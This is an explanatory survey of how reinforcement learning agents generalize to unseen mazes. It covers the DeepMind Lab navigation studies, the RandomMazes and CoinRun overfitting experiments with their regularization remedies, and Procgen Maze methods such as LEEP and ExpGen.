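| Large | New each episode | 27.3 | 28.2 | 15.4 | 15.0 |

When the goal never moves, the agent has nothing to discover during an episode, and its first trip is about as quick as later ones. Even the agent without memory did fairly well in these mazes. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that it had either stored a reaction to each view in its weights or learned to follow walls. They also trained a separate classifier to predict this agent's position from its network's internal features. In the small maze, the classifier chose the correct location out of 50 in 64.3% of cases, compared with 2% for guessing. They took this as a sign that the network had memorized the maze in its weights.

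In the small maze with a moving goal, the agent with memory took about half as long to return to the goal as it had taken to find it. In the large maze, no agent was clearly faster on later trips, although each had trained in that same maze. Mirowski and colleagues expected that randomly generated mazes would strain their agents' limited memory.

### Five stages and two measures

Dhiman and colleagues generated 1,100 mazes, 1,000 for training and 100 for testing. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 for an apple, and lost 0.2 for touching a wall. An episode lasted 1,200 steps, and the agent reappeared in the maze each time it reached the goal. The agent was a simplified version of Mirowski and colleagues' most elaborate agent. It had a memory, received the current image and its last action and reward, and learned to predict distances and to recognize when it had returned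 to an earlier position.

The researchers then randomized the task in five stages. A random start places the agent at a new position each time it reappears, and a random goal changes position every episode. In stages 1 to 4, they trained and tested each agent in a single maze, repeating this for ten mazes. In stage 5, every training episode used a maze drawn from the 1,000.

The first measure, which they call Latency-1:>1, compares the time to find the goal with the time to find it again. Let N be the number of times the agent reaches the goal in an episode and τ_i the step at which it does so for the ith time. Then

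time ratio = (N − 1) · τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

The ratio is the duration of the first search divided by the average duration of the later trips. An agent that reaches the goal at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 takes 300 steps to find it and 100 steps for each return, so its ratio is 300 / 100 = 3. A ratio of 1 means that finding the goal once did not speed up later trips.

The second measure, Distance-inefficiency, compares the distance traveled with the shortest path:

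distance ratio = (d₂ + … + d_N) / (p₂ + … + p_N)

Here d_i is the distance the agent covers on its ith trip, and p_i is the approximate length of the shortest path from the start of that trip to the goal. The sum leaves out the first trip because no agent can take the shortest path to a goal it hasn't found. A ratio of 1 means the agent always took the shortest path.

The time ratio is about 1 both for an agent that knows the goal's position from training and for one that searches the maze from scratch on every trip. The distance ratio distinguishes them, because it is near 1 for the first agent and much larger for the second.

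Both measures exclude episodes in which the agent reached the goal fewer than two times, so an agent that seldom finds the goal is judged on its luckier episodes. Averaging the time ratio over episodes also inflates it. Suppose an agent without memory needs 100 steps for one trip and 200 for the other, in either order. Its ratio is 0.5 or 2, depending on the order, and the average of the two is 1.25. An average slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of memory, and an average close to 1 is good evidence against it.

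### What the agents did in each stage

Dhiman and colleagues published the ratios as charts. In outline, they show:

| Stage | Start | Goal | Maze | Time ratio | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | About 1 | About 1 |
| 2 | Random | Fixed | Fixed | About 1 | About 1 |
| 3 | Fixed | Random | Fixed | Above 1 on average | Above 1 |
| 4 | Random | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
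| 5 | Random | Random | Random | About 1 | Large |

When the goal was fixed, the agents took nearly the shortest path every time because they had learned its location during training. When the goal was random but the maze was fixed, they returned to the goal faster than they had first found it, though not by the shortest path. They already knew the walls from training and only had to remember the goal's location in each episode.

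Dhiman and colleagues also tested agents trained on 1,000 mazes, using the same ten mazes as before. These agents no longer returned to the goal faster than they had first found it, even though all ten mazes were in their training set.

They then tested agents on the 100 unseen mazes after training on 10, 100, 500 or 1,000. The average reward rose between 10 and 100 training mazes and then stayed flat. The two ratios provided no evidence that the agents used what they had seen earlier in the episode. Dhiman and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned an average exploration strategy, for which 100 mazes provided enough variety. Removing the apples or the random wall textures at test time made no difference distinguishable from the variation in the results.

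### Junction tests and attention maps

To see how the agent trained on 1,000 mazes was exploring, the researchers put it into two very simple ones, each with only two routes to the goal. In the first, a square loop, the agent set off in whatever direction it was facing. Over 100 episodes, it took the shorter route 50.4% of the time, with a spread of 12.8 percentage points. A perfect agent would have to guess on its first trip in each episode, but with six trips per episode it would take the shorter route about 92% of the time.

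The second maze has a junction where the choice doesn't depend on the direction the agent faces at the start. The agent took the shorter route there 42.6% of the time, with a spread of 35.1 points. With a spread that wide, the agent could have chosen well in some episodes and badly in others, so the square loop is the more convincing test. Both mazes also look different from the training mazes. Dhiman and colleagues regard them as easier, but an agent may find an unusual maze harder than its simple layout suggests.

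They also made attention maps by computing how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the agent's training loss. For most of an episode, only a thin band across the center of the image mattered. They think this band contains the information needed for navigation, which is plausible because it shows where the walls ahead are. They planned to check this by training agents on the band alone. The maps don't help explain the failure, since they showed the same narrow band for an agent trained and tested in a single maze as for one trained on 1,000.

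### Memorized mazes or a search habit

An agent can do badly in new mazes because it has memorized its training mazes or because it has learned only a general search habit, such as walking until something blocks the way. An agent with only such a habit should do about equally well in old and new mazes, and should take about as long to return to a goal as it took to find it.

The fixed-maze results suggest memorization. The agents in stages 1 and 2 had the goal's position in their weights before an episode began, and Mirowski and colleagues' agent without memory could recognize places in its maze from a single image. The inference is reasonable but not directly tested, because neither study moved these agents to a new maze. The lower reward after training on ten mazes is also consistent with memorization, but Dhiman and colleagues report those agents' results only for unseen mazes, so the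 generalization gap is unknown.

The results for 1,000 training mazes suggest that the agents learned a search habit. If they had memorized those mazes, they should have found their way back efficiently in the ten test mazes taken from the training set, but they didn't. Training on more mazes didn't help them in new ones either. Their behavior in the square loop is also consistent with a search habit, because heading off in the direction one is facing works the same way in any maze. This failure therefore differs from the memorization seen in the gridworld agents, which mastered their training levels.

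It is less clear why the agents searched instead of memorizing the mazes. The gridworld agents could memorize 1,000 levels, but a first-person agent has to identify the maze from a series of partial views, and the random wall textures removed an easy clue. Unlike Mirowski and colleagues' agent, the simplified agent also lacked a direct reading of its own speed, which would help it track its position. Longer training or a better memory might have changed the outcome, and the study tested only one algorithm.

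Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) showed in *RL²* that other agents could do better. They trained a recurrent agent on 1,000 small first-person mazes. It played each maze for two consecutive episodes, keeping its memory between them, and was trained to maximize its total reward over both. Each step reduced the reward by 0.04, so returning to the target quickly increased the total. In 1,000 new mazes of the same size, the agent needed an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In larger mazes than it had trained on, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8.

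These agents evidently remembered something about a maze that was new to them, although sometimes an agent forgot where the target was and went exploring again. The figures also come from the best of several runs, which varied greatly. Still, they show that deep reinforcement learning can teach an agent to reuse what it finds in a new maze. Duan and colleagues used a different training algorithm, different mazes and different rewards from Dhiman and colleagues, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

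Later work with stronger memories supports the same conclusion. In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019), an agent with an added memory module reached an invisible goal faster each time it reappeared within an episode. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes recurrent agents whose paths grew shorter over repeated attempts in random 10 by 10 mazes. The algorithms tested in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* succeeded in small random mazes but did worse than a human player in large ones.

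### An agent with a map

Dhiman and colleagues' agents had to build any map themselves, but Brunner, Richter and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent an overhead map with an X at the target. The agent sees the DeepMind Lab maze in first person. The map does not show the agent's position, but it has a rough compass that shows which way it is facing.

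The agent has four parts. One network turns each view into a small overhead sketch of the visible walls. A second joins these sketches as the agent moves and matches the result against the full map to calculate a probability for every possible position. A third part learns which squares on the map are walls, open floor or the target, and a fixed planning algorithm then computes the direction of the shortest path from every square. The last part, trained with A3C, chooses the moves. The agent earns extra reward for moving in the computed direction and for reducing uncertainty about its position.

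Brunner and colleagues trained the agent on only 100 mazes, 20 in each of five sizes from 5 by 5 to 13 by 13 squares. They tested it on 900 others, 100 in each of nine sizes up to 21 by 21, and allowed 4,500 steps per maze:

| Maze width in squares | 5 to 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 93% | 93% | 91% |

The largest test mazes have about three times as much open space as the largest training mazes. When the agent found the target, it usually took a route close to the shortest one, but it used considerably more steps than a version that always had its exact position and the best direction, mostly because it kept turning to look around.

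Neither memorized routes nor a search habit that ignored the map could produce these results. But the agent had a lot of help. The researchers supplied the map, wrote the path planner by hand, and trained the agent using its true position. Each episode also ended at the target, so the agent never had to remember a goal it had found. The experiment therefore shows that 100 mazes can be enough to learn to read a map, which is easier than making one from memory. *Learning to Navigate in Mazes with Novel Layouts using Abstract Top-down Maps* (Zhao and Wong, 2024) later took up the same task with an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses an overhead map to navigate new layouts.

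## RandomMazes and CoinRun

Dhiman and colleagues used at most 1,000 training mazes. In December 2018, Cobbe and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published experiments in which agents with a partial view trained on up to 256,000 mazes. These agents mastered their training mazes, but they needed far more of them than the gridworld agents did to play new mazes equally well. Cobbe and colleagues also tested six remedies for overfitting, but only in a platform game.

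### How RandomMazes works

Each RandomMazes level is a square maze between 3 and 25 squares wide, with every width equally likely. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm. It starts with every cell walled off from its neighbors and goes through the walls in random order, removing a wall only if no route yet connects the cells on either side. The finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells, so an agent that takes a wrong turn runs into a dead end and has to go back.

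The agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of squares around it. Its only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the goal, and the episode ends there or after 500 steps. The average episode return is therefore proportional to the percentage of mazes solved, which Cobbe and colleagues report. Detours don't lower this percentage as long as the agent reaches the goal in time.

The patch can show all of a very small maze, but it covers at most 81 of the 625 squares (13%) in the largest. The agent has to remember where it has been, so its convolutional network feeds into an LSTM, a recurrent layer that learns what to keep from earlier steps. The agent learned with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of training mazes.

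### From 1,000 to 128,000 mazes

The following figures are averages over three runs:

| Training mazes | Training mazes solved (%) | New mazes solved (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.09 | 68.13 | 24.0 |
| 16,000 | 99.19 | 87.49 | 11.7 |
| 64,000 | 98.64 | 97.71 | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.06 | 99.10 | 0.0 |

Agents that got a new maze in every episode solved 99.36% of the test mazes, so training on 128,000 mazes worked about as well as training on an unlimited number. In BASIC, the gap had almost disappeared at 1,000 levels.

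The 68% test score after training on 1,000 mazes is partly due to the many small mazes in the test set. Another version of the paper reports the same training scores but much lower test scores of 37.03% after 1,000 training mazes and 92.25% after 64,000, apparently because only test mazes more than 20 squares wide were counted. If so, the agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved about two-thirds of all new mazes but little more than a third of the large ones. The lower test scores can't be compared with the training scores to measure the generalization gap, because the training scores cover mazes of every size.

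### Why the training score rises

The agents solved a larger share of their training mazes when the training set contained more mazes. Image classifiers usually show the opposite pattern, since larger training sets are harder to fit. The result also differs from the gridworld experiments with random rewards, where training return fell as the number of levels grew.

Cobbe and colleagues offer an explanation for a similar pattern in CoinRun-Platforms, a game in which the agent collects several coins. The average training score fell from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, then rose to 15.15 with 409,600. They attribute the rise to an "implicit curriculum". The levels vary in difficulty, and an agent trained on many of them is more likely to learn skills that transfer between training levels, including the hard ones.

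This explanation also fits the mazes. Memorizing a route through one maze doesn't help an agent in the next, but learning to search systematically does, and it can also help the agent solve large training mazes that it seldom solved by luck. An agent with more training mazes also repeats each one less often. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so 256 million steps contain at least 512,000 episodes. An agent with 1,000 mazes therefore plays each one more than 500 times on average, while an agent with 256,000 may play each one only a few times, which leaves little opportunity to memorize it.

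The rise is uneven, however. The training scores for 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 mazes are all between 92% and 94%, and their differences are within the variation between runs, but the score for 8,000 mazes is 98.47%. With more training steps, the agents trained on few mazes might also have memorized the mazes they still failed.

### Partial view and memory

At 1,000 mazes, these agents behaved differently from the first-person agents of Dhiman and colleagues, which showed no sign of having memorized their 1,000 mazes. A partial view evidently doesn't prevent memorization. But the RandomMazes agents had an easier view, because they saw a small piece of the floor plan from above.

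Seeing only part of the maze may make a general strategy harder to learn. An agent that sees the whole maze can in principle work out its next move from the current view. A RandomMazes agent has to combine the current view with what it remembers, so it must also learn what to remember. A recurrent network can respond to the whole sequence of views so far, which may identify a familiar maze even when the current view looks like many others, but a new maze produces a sequence the network has never seen.

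Experiments in CoinRun, a platform game, provide some evidence that relying on memory can hurt generalization. The agent has to know its own speed, which Cobbe and colleagues drew in the corner of the image in their main experiments. They also tried agents that had to infer their speed from several successive images or with a recurrent network, and these agents generalized less well.

In the mazes, the effect of the agent's partial view is hard to separate from other difficulties, because the experiments had no version in which the agent saw the whole maze, and large mazes also have longer routes and more dead ends. Cobbe and colleagues observed that agents with an LSTM approach the best possible strategy if they get enough data and training time, so the LSTM can represent a good strategy. They left open whether another kind of recurrent network would find one from fewer mazes.

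### The CoinRun baseline

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and the coin is the only reward. The picture is always centered on the character.

All tests of remedies used 500 training levels. With a small entropy bonus as the only remedy, the agents solved 99.16% of their training levels and 80.25% of new ones. An average episode lasts about 100 steps, so they played each training level roughly 5,000 times. With unlimited training levels, the same network solved 98.29% of new ones, which leaves about 18 percentage points for a remedy to gain. Adding levels alone raised the share of new levels solved to 84.84% with 1,000 training levels and 90.92% with 2,000.

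After training on 500 levels, a plain convolutional network with three layers solved only 70.54% of new levels, about ten percentage points less than the baseline network solved without any other remedy.

Deep reinforcement learning researchers had seldom used the standard remedies for overfitting from image classification. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this was because the remedies bring no visible benefit when agents train and test on the same levels.

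### Six remedies

An L2 penalty, also called weight decay, adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the network's weights θ:

loss + (w/2) · (θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, write out what this does to each update. With learning rate α,

θ ← (1 − αw) · θ − α · (gradient of the original loss)

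Every update shrinks each weight by a small fraction, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep increasing it. A weight that matters in only one level is increased less often than one that matters in all of them.

During training, dropout repeatedly selects units at random, each with probability p, and sets their outputs to zero. The network therefore can't depend on one particular combination of units, because some of them will often be missing.

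Batch normalization rescales the values inside the network. For a value x in a given layer, it computes

(x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of such values over the current batch of training examples. The same picture therefore produces slightly different values in different batches, and this noise can act against overfitting. In testing, a running average replaces the statistics of the batch.

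Cobbe and colleagues augmented the images by covering several rectangles of each one with random colors. This may hide a small background detail that identifies the level, while the agent still has to act sensibly on what it can see.

The last two remedies add randomness to the agent's behavior. In random action replacement, usually called ε-greedy, the simulator has a probability ε at each step of replacing the agent's choice with a random action. A higher entropy bonus has a similar effect by encouraging the policy itself to be more random.

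Cobbe and colleagues published the effects as charts. In outline, they found:

| Remedy | Setting | Training steps | Effect on the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Best at w = 0.0001 | 256 million | Clear gain |
| Dropout | Best at p = 0.1 | 512 million | Smaller gain than L2 |
| Batch normalization | After every convolutional layer | 256 million | Significant gain |
| Image augmentation | Random colored rectangles | 256 million | Significant gain |
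| Random action replacement | ε up to 0.2 | 512 million | Larger gain than any of the above |
| Higher entropy bonus | Up to 0.1, against 0.01 in the baseline | 512 million | About the same as random actions |

The ranking of these methods is a little less certain than it looks. Agents with added randomness learned more slowly, so Cobbe and colleagues trained them for twice as long as those with an L2 penalty, batch normalization or augmentation. Agents with dropout were also trained for longer and still did worse than those with L2, so extra steps alone don't guarantee a large gain. The researchers appear to have picked the best settings by test score, which would make those settings look slightly better than they are.

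All the remedies were also tried on the same 500 levels, so the variation between the three to five runs for each setting reflects only randomness in training. A different set of 500 levels might have favored a different remedy.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, had already tried L2 and dropout on Atari games, training an agent in one mode of a game and testing it in others. They found that high dropout rates could stop agents from learning at all. To combine the two methods, they chose an L2 weight of 0.0001 and dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.1 in different layers, close to the values that later worked best in CoinRun. The combination made training more stable and results in other modes more consistent.

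### Combining the remedies

Combining L2 regularization, batch normalization and augmentation produced only a slightly higher test score in CoinRun than using one of them alone. If each had removed a separate cause of overfitting, their gains should have roughly added up. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the three methods may all address similar causes. They also had little success combining either kind of added randomness with the other methods, and couldn't explain why.

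The remedies do affect the network differently. *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) reports that in CoinRun, batch normalization changed the overall size of the weights, whereas randomized actions did not. Augmentation also left it largely unchanged but kept the policy from stabilizing. These differences don't refute the suggestion of a common cause, because two remedies could correct the same weakness in different ways.

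Igl and colleagues studied how the noise added by regularization methods such as dropout can harm training. If dropout disturbs the policy while the agent is collecting training data, the agent may make a fatal move and never see the rest of the level. Noise in the critic's predictions also makes the updates less accurate. In their experiments, methods that add noise could even lower performance when combined with other regularization methods.

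Their solution, Selective Noise Injection, turns the noise off while the agent plays and whenever the critic makes a prediction. The policy update is then a mixture:

update = λ · (update without noise) + (1 − λ) · (update with noise in the policy)

They combined this with a penalty on how much information the network's internal features carry about the picture, and reported a large improvement over the best earlier results on CoinRun.

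Their account is plausible for dropout, but fatal moves can't be the whole problem, because random action replacement also causes them and was one of the two most helpful remedies. Unlike dropout, random actions don't alter the critic's calculations. They also take the agent to places it would not otherwise visit, which may make up for the lost episodes.

### Why added randomness helped more in CoinRun

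Zhang and colleagues concluded from the gridworld mazes that adding randomness does not prevent serious overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues cite this result, but they found that adding randomness reduced overfitting more than the other methods they tried.

The two conclusions are compatible, since a method can reduce the gap without closing it. Both studies found an improvement, but they disagree about its size. Random starts and sticky actions raised the return in new BASIC mazes only slightly. Cobbe and colleagues claim a larger improvement, but they don't claim that their agents played new levels as well as old ones, and the later gains by Igl and colleagues suggest there was still room to improve.

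Much of the gridworld evidence comes from flipping rewards, which tests whether an agent can still memorize. Cobbe and colleagues instead measured how well agents play new levels when a general rule exists, and never randomized the rewards. A remedy can make the general rule easier to find without removing the agent's capacity to memorize, as regularizers did in the image experiments.

The kind of randomness may account for some of the remaining difference, which is in the size of the gain on ordinary levels. Sticky actions often repeat a move the agent would have chosen anyway. With ε at 0.075, one of the values Cobbe and colleagues used, a 100-step episode contains only about seven or eight random actions, but they are unrelated to what the agent was doing.

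A wrong move in a gridworld maze usually wastes a step or two, whereas in CoinRun it can spoil a jump and end the episode. A CoinRun agent trained with random actions may therefore have to learn to keep a safe distance from obstacles in general. CoinRun's view also follows the character, so each deviation shows the obstacles from a new position, a little like image augmentation. In BASIC, a deviation changes only the agent's position on the grid.

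Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of random actions to vary between games and to be smaller in games that are already highly random. Existing randomness can't explain the weak effect in the gridworld, because its rules are deterministic. Even within CoinRun, *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* found the effect very sensitive to the batch size, the number of examples in each update.

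The two studies hardly conflict on the entropy bonus, because Cobbe and colleagues varied it deliberately, while the gridworld study did not compare agents with larger and smaller bonuses.

Cobbe and colleagues didn't try the remedies in RandomMazes, so their results don't show whether random actions help an agent that must find its way past walls and dead ends. RandomMazes would have been a good place to settle this, because its agents had a gap of 15 percentage points with 4,000 training mazes, close to the 19 in CoinRun.

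## Procgen's Maze game and later explanations

A year after the RandomMazes experiments, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels. One of them, Maze, became a common test of whether agents can handle mazes they weren't trained on. Agents trained in the usual way on a few hundred levels did only a little better on new ones than an agent that can't see the maze. Later researchers offered an explanation and found ways to narrow the gap between performance on training levels and new ones.

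### The game and its early scores

In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The generator builds mazes by the same method and in the same range of sizes as RandomMazes. It also varies the position of the cheese and the colors and textures of the corridors. The main difference from RandomMazes is that the agent sees the whole maze at every step, as a 64-by-64-pixel image. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) gives a limit of 500 steps per episode.

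The agent earns 10 points for finding the cheese and none for anything else. An average return of 5.6 means it solved 56% of its mazes within the time limit, regardless of speed.

Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 training levels and 200 million steps for the hard version of each game. For the easy version, which needs about an eighth of the computing power, they recommended 200 levels and 25 million steps. All the Maze scores below are for the easy version with 200 training levels.

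Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) report in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* that agents trained with PPO averaged 9.1 on their training levels and 5.6 on new ones. Training for twice as long raised the averages only slightly, to 9.45 and 5.78.

The 5.6 is worse than it looks. To find out what score is trivially achievable, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations blanked out, and in the easy version of Maze they put that score at 5. Many mazes are presumably small enough to solve by wandering about for 500 steps. They therefore rescale returns as

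(R − 5) / (10 − 5)

On this scale, PPO scores 0.82 on the training levels and 0.12 on new ones.

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) argues that researchers should always report a generalization gap alongside the return of a random policy on the same levels. Keshari's eight games did not include Maze, but they included Heist, in which the agent must also collect keys and open locks in a maze. After 8 million training steps, agents earned 2.88 on new Heist levels, compared with 3.15 for random moves. Training for 25 million steps did not raise their return on new levels, although they earned 6.94 on their training levels, where random moves earned 3.54. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, but the Heist result agrees with the 2.4 that Zisselman and colleagues report for PPO on new levels.

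### Uncertainty about a maze in full view

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) ask how an agent should behave in a new level if it has seen only a few others. They argue that it should behave differently from a classifier, because it can try again when its first attempt fails.

They demonstrated this with pictures of clothing. The agent has to name the item in a picture and loses a point for each wrong guess, up to a limit of 20 guesses. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures repeated its first guess for each picture, so if that guess was wrong, the rest were too. An agent that tried the most likely answer first, then the second most likely, and so on, did better on new pictures. Both did equally well in training, where the first guess was right and a plan for wrong guesses would have earned nothing.

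The same argument can be put in general terms. The training levels D are compatible with many different possibilities for how the game works in levels the agent hasn't seen. Call each possibility M, let P(M|D) be its probability given the training levels, and let J_M(π) be the return that policy π would earn if M were true. The expected return in new levels is then

J(π) = Σ P(M|D) · J_M(π)

where the sum is over all possibilities M. Each new level is like an episode in which someone has secretly picked one of them, and the agent has to act without knowing which. This makes the task a partially observed one even though the agent sees the whole maze. What the agent lacks is knowledge of what the picture means. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge and POMDP stands for partially observed Markov decision process.

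The equation holds exactly only if the probabilities assigned before training were correct, and nobody has such probabilities for a real game. But the qualitative point doesn't depend on them. Ordinary training optimizes return on levels where nothing is left uncertain, so it tends to produce a policy that never hedges.

### A two-maze example

Suppose each maze is a corridor of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle, the cheese is at the left or right end, and the generator chooses the corridor's color independently of the cheese's position. The agent trains on two mazes, a blue one with the cheese on the left and a green one with the cheese on the right.

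The rules "go left if the maze is blue and right if it is green" and "go to the cheese" both work perfectly in the two training mazes, so nothing in those mazes favors one rule over the other. If the network has learned the color rule and the third maze is blue with the cheese on the right, the mouse goes left, finds nothing, and keeps pushing against the wall until its 500 steps are up.

Two other policies would avoid this. One has no memory. It tosses a coin whenever the mouse is in the middle and returns to the middle from an empty end. The other remembers what it has tried, so it goes left first and then right if it finds nothing there. With a reward of 1 for the cheese, multiplied by 0.99 for every step taken, the average returns are:

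| Policy | Two training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the color | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Toss a coin in the middle | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Try left, then right | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The color rule works slightly better in training, so training selects it, but in new mazes it gives the wrong direction half the time. Even with a 50% chance that the network had instead learned to go to the cheese, its expected return in new mazes would be only 0.74, well below that of either cautious policy.

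More training mazes would remove the problem. Each added maze has an even chance of contradicting the color rule, so the rule has only about a one in a thousand chance of fitting ten more. When several rules fit, the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, and the explanation by Ghosh and colleagues does not predict which it will be.

### Where randomness helps

The coin toss resembles the random actions and entropy bonuses that researchers had already tried. Ghosh and colleagues use another example to show that such randomness has to be in the right place. An agent moves down a branching tree, choosing left or right n times. The goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row, and the agent doesn't know which. After reaching a wrong end, it starts again at the top.

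The best policy without memory tosses a coin at the top and then keeps going in the same direction, so it reaches the goal in half of its attempts. If there are ten choices and the agent has a 10% chance of a wrong move at each one below the top, it succeeds in only ½ · 0.9⁹, or 19%, of attempts. An agent that tosses a coin at every choice succeeds in one attempt out of 1,024. An agent that never randomizes always ends up in the same place, so it never reaches a goal on the other side.

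An entropy bonus encourages randomness in every state, regardless of how much the agent has learned about it. This may partly explain why such measures helped only a little in the gridworld mazes.

In Heist, some randomness still seems to be better than none. Keshari found that networks earned 2.88 on new levels when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but the same networks earned 0.45, far less than random moves, when they always took the most probable action. Keshari thinks that these agents may have repeated failing moves, like the mouse at the blue wall, but did not isolate the cause. Several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect, which could split the best move's probability among them. Counting equivalent actions together did not bring the return up to that of random moves, though, so this can't be the whole explanation. In FruitBot, however, where the agent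 steers past barriers, always taking the most probable action was better.

### LEEP: an ensemble that can disagree

Ghosh and colleagues based a method called LEEP on their explanation. It trains four PPO policies, each on its own random selection from the training levels. If several rules fit these levels, the four policies may learn different ones, and disagreement between them is a sign that the agent is uncertain. A combined policy π gives each action a probability based on the policy π_i that favors it most:

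π(a|s) = max_i π_i(a|s) / Σ_b max_i π_i(b|s)

The sum in the denominator is over all actions b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two of the four policies choose left with probability 0.97, the other two choose right with probability 0.97, and each gives its remaining three moves 0.01. The largest probability that any policy gives a move is then 0.97 for left and for right, and 0.01 for each of the other two moves. The combined policy therefore goes left or right with probability 0.97/1.96, or about 49%, each. If all four policies choose left with probability 0.97, so does the combined policy. The agent thus acts more randomly where its policies disagree.

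Each policy also has an extra term in its training loss:

loss(π_i) = PPO loss + α · KL(π_i ‖ π)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so a policy can specialize in its own levels only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty for differing from the combined policy. Ghosh and colleagues set α to 1.

In Maze, Zisselman and colleagues measured a return of 6.6 on new levels for LEEP and 5.6 for PPO. When Ghosh and colleagues trained on only 50 levels, PPO's return on new levels fell during training and ended up lower than that of the initial, untrained network. LEEP avoided this. Using four policies without the extra loss term worked better than PPO but not as well as LEEP, so both the multiple policies and the loss term contribute.

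LEEP still failed in about a third of new mazes. When its policies disagree, it moves more or less at random, which is a slow way to search a maze.

### ExpGen: learning to search

Zisselman and colleagues replaced the random moves with a policy trained to explore. This explorer gets no reward for cheese. At each step its reward is

r(s_t) = log ‖s_t − s_t′‖

where s_t is the current picture at reduced resolution and s_t′ is the second most similar picture from earlier in the episode. The reward is high in places that look unlike those the explorer has already visited. It also learns to avoid the cheese, because finding it ends the episode and stops the rewards. The explorer has a recurrent network and so can remember where it has been.

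After training on 200 mazes, the explorer's return was 1.7% lower in new mazes than in the training mazes, compared with 38.8% lower for agents trained to find the cheese. An appendix gives a drop of 7.7% for the explorer with the settings described here, so 1.7% may be a lucky result, but the difference between the two kinds of agent is large either way.

Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for reaching the cheese can memorize the one specific route in each level, while exploration is more varied. They leave a theoretical explanation open. A simple rule for exploring also works in every one of these mazes. Because the mazes have no loops, an agent that keeps a wall on its right eventually passes through every square.

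The full method, ExpGen, combines the explorer with ten ordinary PPO policies. At each step, each policy chooses an action, and if at least six agree, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the explorer controls the agent for a random number of steps. If the number were fixed, the agent could get stuck between two squares, with the explorer moving it one way and the ten policies moving it back.

The following table lists Maze returns, averaged over ten runs, after training on 200 levels. UCB-DrAC trains on altered copies of the pictures. IDAAC, by Raileanu and Fergus, separates the actor from the critic and discourages reliance on irrelevant features.

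| Method | Training levels | New levels | New levels, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 | 0.12 |
| UCB-DrAC | 8.5 | 6.3 | 0.26 |
| IDAAC | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.12 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 | 0.32 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.3 | 0.66 |

IDAAC has the smallest generalization gap, 0.8, only because it also did badly on its training levels. It was the leading method on Procgen overall before ExpGen, so methods that work well in other games don't necessarily help in mazes.

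Zisselman and colleagues described ExpGen's score of 8.3 with 200 training levels as the state of the art in 2023. Later methods may have exceeded it.

The explorer accounts for most of the improvement. Replacing it with random moves lowered the return on new levels to 6.2, while reducing the ensemble from ten policies to four lowered it only from 8.2 to 8.0. ExpGen probably uses far more training steps than PPO because it trains eleven networks, but doubling PPO's training steps raised its return by only about 0.2.

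Adding a memory to an ordinary PPO agent did not help. The agent's return was 9.5 on training levels and 5.4 on new ones. This fits the explanation by Ghosh and colleagues. An agent needs a memory to search a new maze efficiently, but an agent that already knows its 200 training mazes has no reason to learn to search.

ExpGen's higher score does not mean that its networks interpret the images better. Its ten policies are ordinary PPO policies, and an agent that searched every maze systematically could score well without recognizing the cheese. The score ignores the number of steps, so it can't distinguish searching the maze from using the image to find the route, though a measure like Dhiman and colleagues' distance ratio could.

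Cobbe and colleagues also tested larger networks, with two and four times as many filters in each layer and therefore about four and sixteen times as many weights. Larger networks did better on new levels on average over the 16 games, though the improvement varied by game. The small convolutional network that researchers often used for Atari games hardly learned at all.

### Players who saw only part of the maze

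Agents can also learn to search by copying people. For *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 human demonstrations, 20 in each of 200 levels. Some players saw the whole maze, while the "blindfolded" ones saw only the mouse's immediate surroundings and had to look for the cheese. The networks trained to copy the players all saw the whole maze, but those that copied blindfolded players did better in new mazes.

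The paper includes an upper limit on how much worse a copied policy can be than the best one. One term in it grows in proportion to

√(I/m)

where m is the number of levels with demonstrations and I is the amount of information about the particular level that the player used. With 200 levels, halving this term takes either 800 levels or players who use a quarter as much information. The limit also has a term for mistakes caused by the blindfold, which matters less in Maze because a detour costs nothing.

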